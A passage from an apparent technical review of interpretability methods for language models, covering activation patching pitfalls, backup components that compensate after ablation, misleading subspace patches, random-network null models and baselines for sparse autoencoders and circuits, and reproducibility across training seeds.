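The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is above zero. The natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). They score 0.25 through u₁ and 0.5 through u₂. The class-B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both score zero.

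A researcher who wants to turn B into A adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5. The intervention appears to work, but the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation, so it produces the answer in a way the network never does. The same intervention moves the other B activation to class A through u₁, as a natural input might. An intervention can therefore be misleading on one input and reasonable on another.

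Replacing a class-A activation with the mean of its own class would also change the verdict, even though the mean contains nothing from class B. The two class-A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero.

An unnatural activation can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to their network. At a context value of 0.9, the network classifies all the natural activations as before but assigns the patched activation to the third class. A researcher who tested only lower context values would have missed this.

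Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing interventions that stray from natural activations, and in one language model they did so without losing interchange accuracy. They caution that a smaller difference lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A simpler precaution is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if it lies more than 2 units (similar to standard deviations) from the natural average. This default looks much too strict for activations with many entries. If natural activations followed a bell curve in 512 dimensions, a typical one would lie about 23 units from the average (√512). Setting the threshold from held-out natural activations would be better.

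### When other components compensate

McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts. They compared the direct effect, which is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its original value, with the total effect, which is the change when later components are also allowed to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

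When McGrath and colleagues removed one layer's attention heads, later layers compensated in two ways. The heads in a later layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers (which process each token separately) lowered the leading answer's logit less than they normally do. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues call the increased contribution from other heads the "hydra effect". It appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off components at random during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused the effect.

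Ablation can make the most important parts of a circuit look unimportant if other components compensate for their loss. In GPT-2 small, three heads help to copy "Mary" to the end of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

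The backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component under any score that measures components one at a time in the intact model. Their method removes the main heads and measures how much more each remaining head then matters. It ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. However, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

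Compensation also occurs after milder damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it after the weights of certain heads were stored at low precision, which degrades the heads but leaves them active.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that "backup" components switch on when another component fails. They varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that did most to determine whether each of four language models judged a statement true or false. A later component's contribution should stay flat and then rise if the component switches on, but follow a straight line if it always responds in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well. Most of the slopes were negative. These results suggest that the later components oppose the main signal all the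 time, and that an ablation only removes what they were opposing.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line. They also chose directions whose weights favored or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to other components. Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

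### Directions that work but may not be used

Researchers also patch single directions within a component and leave the rest of its activation unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x by computing three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputting 2·h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the signal.

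Now consider just the plane of h₁ and h₂, where an input of 1 gives the point (1, 0) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0). A researcher patches from 5 into 1 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The two points lie at distances 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Moving the first point this far along v adds (2, 2) to it.
3. The patched point is (3, 2).

Since h₂ is now 2 and h₃ is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Patching h₁ alone would have no effect because the output does not depend on it, and neither would patching h₂ alone, because h₂ is zero for both inputs. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂.

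Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched automatically for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. In the MLP of layer 8, patching along the best direction removed 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP activation removed −8%, so the preference grew slightly. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output removed 13.5%, and patching only the part that doesn't affect it removed nothing. In the residual stream after the same layer, the best direction removed 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and it passed the corresponding test, removing 127.5%. The MLP activation has 3,072 dimensions, at least 2,304 of which have no effect on the MLP's output, so a search can draw on many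 directions like h₁.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the small network. The part of h₃ that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction as well.

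This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the same patch gives 5. The part of the diagonal that the weights read points the same way, so it also gives 5. In this network, neither calculation lets the test distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

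Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own work they routinely see much higher interchange accuracy, such as about 85% on one reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that removes about half of the model's preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

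The most convincing evidence against the MLP direction is the patch of the whole layer. If the layer passed the order of the names to later layers, patching its entire activation should have transferred that information. Makelov and colleagues mention another possibility, that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel and patching the direction moves only one of them. They think this is unlikely to be true of as many layers as their results would require. Wu and colleagues would consider such hidden structure an interesting discovery. Both sides can accept that the direction gives some control over the output, but the whole-layer result counts against the further claim that the model normally uses this layer to pass on the order of the names.

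### What a measured effect supports

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the methods supported. In one common pattern, papers reported a patching result as evidence that a component "encodes" something or belongs to "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues judged the strength of each claim largely by its verb, and some researchers use "encodes" loosely, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

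In the landmark example, the patch raised "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 6.0 logits. The patched component might carry the identity of the Eiffel Tower, carry the country it is in, or only promote the word "Paris". Any of these would explain the result on that prompt, but other prompts can distinguish them. With "The language spoken around the Colosseum is", the patch should move the answer from Italian toward French if the component carries the landmark or the country, but not if it only promotes "Paris". With "The Colosseum was completed in the year", the patch should move the answer toward 1889 only if the component carries the landmark's identity.

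These tests would also show whether the component matters beyond a single prompt, though they would not rule out other components that can produce the same changes. Without these tests, the researcher knows only how much a particular change altered the output on particular inputs.

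## Comparison with random networks, random dictionaries and random circuits

A shift of 6.0 logits is hard to judge on its own. If patching a random component of the same size moved the answer by 5 logits, the original shift would be weak evidence that the original component carries the identity of the Eiffel Tower. Researchers need to know what the same procedure returns when there is nothing to find, whether the result is a logit shift, a probe with 80% accuracy or a set of latents whose descriptions score 0.9.

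Researchers can test whether a finding is spurious by building a null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure, and repeating the whole analysis on it. If the claim is that a language model has learned to represent sentiment, the null model might be a network of the same shape with random weights. If the random network yields an equally good sentiment feature, the original result is no evidence that the model learned anything about sentiment. Bank analysts can shuffle their customers' default records and mine the data again, but they have no equivalent of an untrained network.

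### The salmon and the random network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used a dead salmon as a null model for brain imaging in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Because the fish was dead, anything the analysis found had to come from the scanner or the statistics. They showed the fish photographs of people and measured how the scanner's signal changed in each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. At a significance level of 0.001, chance should produce about eight hits. They found 16, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of voxels, no hits remained, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

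*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also trained a probe on the activations of its random language model, a version of BERT, and the probe predicted the sentiment of held-out film reviews better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help much here because the effect is real. A random network still turns the word "terrible" into the same starting vector every time, so the average activation over a review keeps a rough record of its words. The probe can use that record to predict sentiment even though the network has learned nothing.

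Researchers had run similar checks on older methods. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's output, could still look plausible. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes, which give every word an arbitrary label. If a probe can learn those labels too, it may be memorizing words, and its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

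### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test:

1. Run the analysis on the trained model and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe on held-out text.
2. Make B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and run the same analysis on each.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained model. Call this number k.
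4. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with B random networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for the usual 0.05 level if the trained model scores higher than all of them. With 100 it is about 0.01.

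Comparison with random networks works well for a single score per network but badly for thousands of latents tested one by one. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents, a researcher would need 655,359 random networks. Comparing the best latent in the trained network with the best latent in each random one requires far fewer. Twenty random networks are then enough, as they are for a single score, and the comparison accounts for the size of the search because the researcher searches every network in the same way.

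The researchers applied the test to three probes, each time with 100 random networks, and got three different results. For sentiment, they used 1,000 film reviews and a probe at each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. At the 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat BERT at each layer. BERT may still represent sentiment, and its lead over the random networks grew toward the later layers, but the accuracy of these probes is not good evidence that it does.

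For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT do better than the random networks. Most of the information is already in the words, since "the" is always an article and "of" is always a preposition. Much of that information remains after a pass through random layers.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. This supports the claim that the model represents geography, but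 most of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

### What each comparison can rule out

The geography test used a different null model from the sentiment test because it asked a different question, namely what the layers add to the embeddings. Researchers can choose from several null models, most of which need no retraining:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it means if the original does better |
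|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the texts | The network and the texts | The activations carry some information about the label |
| All weights random | The architecture and the texts | Training contributed to the result |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | What the model learned about single tokens | The trained layers contributed to the result |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on what that block learned |
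| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | The individual neurons matter |
| Partly trained model | What the model had learned by that point | Later training contributed to the result |

Shuffling the labels is the most familiar of these and often the weakest. The probe on the random version of BERT would pass this test, because the reviews' words predict their real labels but not shuffled ones. Rotation usually leaves a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. It therefore can't test a claim about directions in general, but it can test a claim about particular neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared BERT's neurons with random directions for a similar purpose.

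### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

When the claim concerns latents, running the whole analysis on a random network includes training a new dictionary on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

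- the ordinary trained model;
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the original;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for each token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

For each dictionary, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents and then judged whether marked tokens fit those descriptions (a fuzzing test). In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was smaller in larger models. The results were similar with ten times as much training text and with other dictionary sizes.

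The latents help explain the scores. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent is active on the word "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. Its description includes the word, so a scoring model can easily tell where the latent is active. The description is fairly accurate, but it describes the text more than anything the network has computed. The control scores badly because "papers" has no consistent vector there for a latent to detect.

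Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve a sparse structure already present in language. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse z unchanged, so an autoencoder may be able to recover z either before or after the multiplication. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network with such a step, the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore both preserve sparsity and create some of it, and the researchers leave open which effect is more important.

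A different measurement does separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most strongly and worked out what share pₜ of the total activation fell on each distinct token t. They then computed the entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in the same way.

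High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control also had high entropy, and its latents were active on many unrelated tokens. But some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and good descriptions, meaning they responded to many different words in a way the description could predict. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Reporting a latent's entropy along with its description score therefore gives much better evidence than reporting the score alone.

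Earlier studies had also found clear differences. According to Heap and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which is consistent with the larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models. A 2024 study of models trained on chess games found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare the way most words are, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

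Heap and colleagues found that average auto-interpretability scores can be high whether or not the network has learned anything. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. Their result is a reason to distrust a paper that reports only such an average, but not to dismiss a particular latent that also passes an intervention test.

Random networks are little help as baselines for intervention tests. For example, researchers often replace a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This measurement is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text very badly either way. For tests like this, researchers can instead keep the trained network and randomize the dictionary.

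### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

An autoencoder has two sets of weights. The encoder decides when each latent is active and how strongly, and the decoder holds the directions that the latents add up to rebuild the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
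- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the thresholds and the directions learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns as usual.

Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. One measured how well a classifier could predict a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single best latent or the best five. Another, called RAVEL, measured whether latents can be used to edit facts. For example, the researchers encode the word "Paris", replace some of its latent values with those from "Tokyo", and decode the result back into the model. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the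 intended change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved.

The following table gives results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tests.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
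| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the fully trained dictionary on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries. Their headline figures compare the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen version. Across two designs and three layers in two models, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds are too few to show that the trained dictionary and the baselines are equal in the remaining comparisons.

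The soft-frozen version, which comes closest overall, is also much less random than its name suggests. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows the decoder to learn

v = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

The vector 0.8r + 0.6u has length 1 (0.64 + 0.36 = 1), a cosine of 0.8 with r and a cosine of 0.6 with u. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to r, so each latent can keep its cosine of 0.8 with r and still reach about 0.6 with nearly any direction that training favors. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given target, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

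Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only close alignment, and a direction with a cosine of 0.6 may be good enough to edit a fact. An ordinary dictionary may be similar to a soft-frozen one early in training. After 10% of the training steps, when one of their unrestricted dictionaries explained 82% of the variance, its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points. The soft-frozen version therefore resembles a partly trained dictionary more than a random one.

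They also tried tighter limits, and the results partly answer this objection. If a direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting point, it can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a target at right angles to that starting point. Under this limit, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, which are modest losses for such a large restriction. But 0.31 is still more than three times what the best random direction would reach. When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score dropped to about 0.56.

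Each measure also depends more on one half of the autoencoder than on the other. Auto-interpretability tests how well a description of a latent predicts when it is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88 on this measure, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, but its encoder was trained without restriction. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Probing also uses only the latents' values, and the frozen encoder scored 0.638 on it, significantly below the trained dictionary's 0.721. The frozen decoder came much closer to the trained dictionary, and in another design, JumpReLU, one version of it scored 0.702 against 0.704. But this comparison mainly suggests that a trained encoder can do well on probing without trained decoder directions.

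In the other two layers tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary had an editing score between about 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score around 0.5, because it would fail at every intended change and leave all the other facts intact. The trained and frozen dictionaries score about the same in these layers, probably because none of them edits facts well.

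The experiments still give good reason not to report these measures without a baseline. A one-latent probing score of 0.70 looks good against the 0.50 for guessing, but much less so against the 0.64 for a random encoder. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept to a degree. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each measure separately. Each dictionary took them about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so many research groups could train the baselines too.

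### Circuits and random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score also needs a comparison, because a score of 0.8 could be impressive or unremarkable depending on how well other subsets of the network's connections would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed a set of statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits.

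Two of the circuits were synthetic. A program called Tracr had compiled short pieces of code into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are the letter x. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

- the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John;
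- a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley";
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a piece of code.

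Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside 40% to 60%. The test is very strict because it ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 2.99 on every prompt when the full model scored 3.00 would fail with a share of zero.

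The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining network are still related to those of the full model. They should be unrelated if the circuit performs all of the model's computation for the task. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that detects both linear and nonlinear dependence, then shuffle the scores many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

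The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. The researchers add a random path, which presumably does nothing useful, to the circuit and record how much the output changes when they remove one of the path's connections. Repeating this at least 1,000 times gives a baseline for useless connections. They then remove each of the circuit's original connections in turn. The circuit fails if removing at least one of them doesn't change the output more than the baseline, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

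| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (synthetic) | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion (synthetic) | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

(The caption of the original results table describes a tick as a rejected hypothesis, but the text and the p-values show that it means a pass.) It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in their main text, but report in their appendix that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stood out from the baseline.

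The synthetic circuits mainly confirm that the tests accept a correct answer. Each circuit performs identically to its model by construction, so the equivalence result is guaranteed, and the researchers couldn't apply the usual calculation because neither ever outperforms the other. For the discovered circuits, failing is more informative than passing. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't contradict the ideal, which is more likely with less data. The induction data set contained only 40 stretches of text, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

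Some of the failures on minimality were nontrivial. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The sufficiency test compares a circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. To pass, a circuit's probability of beating a random one must be significantly above 90%, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the greater-than and Mary and John circuits passed even against those with 90%.

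That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a task needs 50 particular connections, and a random circuit keeps each connection in the model with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it keeps all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so nearly every random circuit will lack at least one connection the task needs. Shi and colleagues therefore calculated how often a random circuit contains the whole published circuit. If the published circuit is responsible for all of the model's performance on the task, a random circuit should be equally faithful only when it contains the published one. The probability of containing the published circuit and the probability of being equally faithful followed roughly similar curves, more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

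They also tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model. But in GPT-2 small, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This effect disappeared when they replaced the missing activations with zeros instead of values from another prompt, so the choice of replacement apparently caused it.

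Many researchers use a simpler comparison with random sets of connections of the same size as the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit beat all 100. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, swaps in a random part of the network of equal size to check that the particular connections matter and not only their number. This test is worth doing, but it is easy to pass because a small random set of connections often contains no complete path from the input to the output, so it can't do the task. The random paths of Shi and colleagues avoid that problem. The test also can't help anyone choose between the 75 circuits, because they all got the highest possible rank.

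A discovery algorithm picks the published circuit from an enormous number of candidates because it scores well, whereas none of these random circuits went through a search. A fairer comparison would run the same algorithm on a network with random weights and score the circuit it returns. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of very small networks have found circuits that seem to explain the behavior even when the weights were random. A circuit can therefore score higher than 100 random circuits and still be no better than what the search would have found in an untrained network.

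## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, data and settings

Running a search on an untrained network shows what the method returns when there is nothing to find. Researchers can then repeat the search on the trained network to see how much of the result depended on one particular run. For example, Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment latents came from one dictionary, one collection of film reviews and one draw of knockoffs, any of which another researcher could have changed.

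Researchers can repeat an analysis by changing only the seed, which sets random choices such as a dictionary's starting weights. They can also run the same method on new data, or keep the data and change a setting that a competent colleague might have chosen differently, such as the size of the dictionary or the value that replaces an ablated activation.

Papers use "seed" to mean different things. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to two seeds, where the seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of text. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the seed determines which prompts the researcher uses, so a new seed means new data.

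### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Two of these circuits, with 28 and 10 connections, have an index of 0.086, which corresponds to three shared connections, since 3 / (28 + 10 − 3) = 3/35 ≈ 0.086.

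A third circuit has 16 connections and an index of 0.571 with the largest circuit, which has 28. Since 0.571 is 16/28, the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. The index can therefore be low just because two circuits differ in size. For example, a circuit of 10 connections inside one of 10,000 would score 0.001.

Chance overlap is usually tiny. Two random sets of k connections from a network with E connections have an expected Jaccard index of about k/(2E − k). For 200 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, this is 0.003.

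Latents are harder to compare. Latent 8905 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 8905 in another, and two independently trained directions are never exactly equal. Researchers must decide which latents to pair and how similar two latents must be to count as a match.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They compared the dictionaries as follows:

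1. Measure the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to give each latent exactly one partner, so that the average similarity is as high as possible.
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

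Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine dictionaries, a typical dictionary had about 35% of its latents missing from all of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30% of their latents.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. Dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries did. These differences help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used that penalty and smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents in both runs.

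An unshared latent can still be meaningful. Latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary points in an almost unrelated direction and responds to fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other dictionary might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish those citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

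Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, about 75% did. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because this study used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and didn't require the encoder directions to match. Many latents recurred in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

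The unstable latents, which rarely recurred, had little individual influence. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

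Some of the instability arises because different sets of directions can cover the same region equally well. Suppose a model represents the days of the week on a circle. One dictionary might cover the circle with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from the nearest directions in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so all three latents would count as unshared even though both dictionaries cover the circle equally well.

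Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale. The unstable latents of different dictionaries mostly lay in the same region of activation space, although individual directions did not recur. The region is broad, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Still, a claim about a group of latents may be reproducible even when no claim about a single member would hold after retraining.

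### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much text a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching method and the same threshold of 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
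|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a latent's counterpart, however similar the two latents were.

The dictionaries trained on less text did nearly as well as the reference on reconstruction. At 25 or 50 million tokens, the remaining gap was usually small, yet more than half of the latents still failed the test for being shared. The usual quality measures are therefore a poor guide to whether another training run would produce the same latents.

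The same-partner figures are probably weaker evidence than they seem. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the matched latents have the same index (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents per dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, a latent that changed little during training could match its partner because both started from the same point. Dictionaries trained from different seeds would presumably overlap less.

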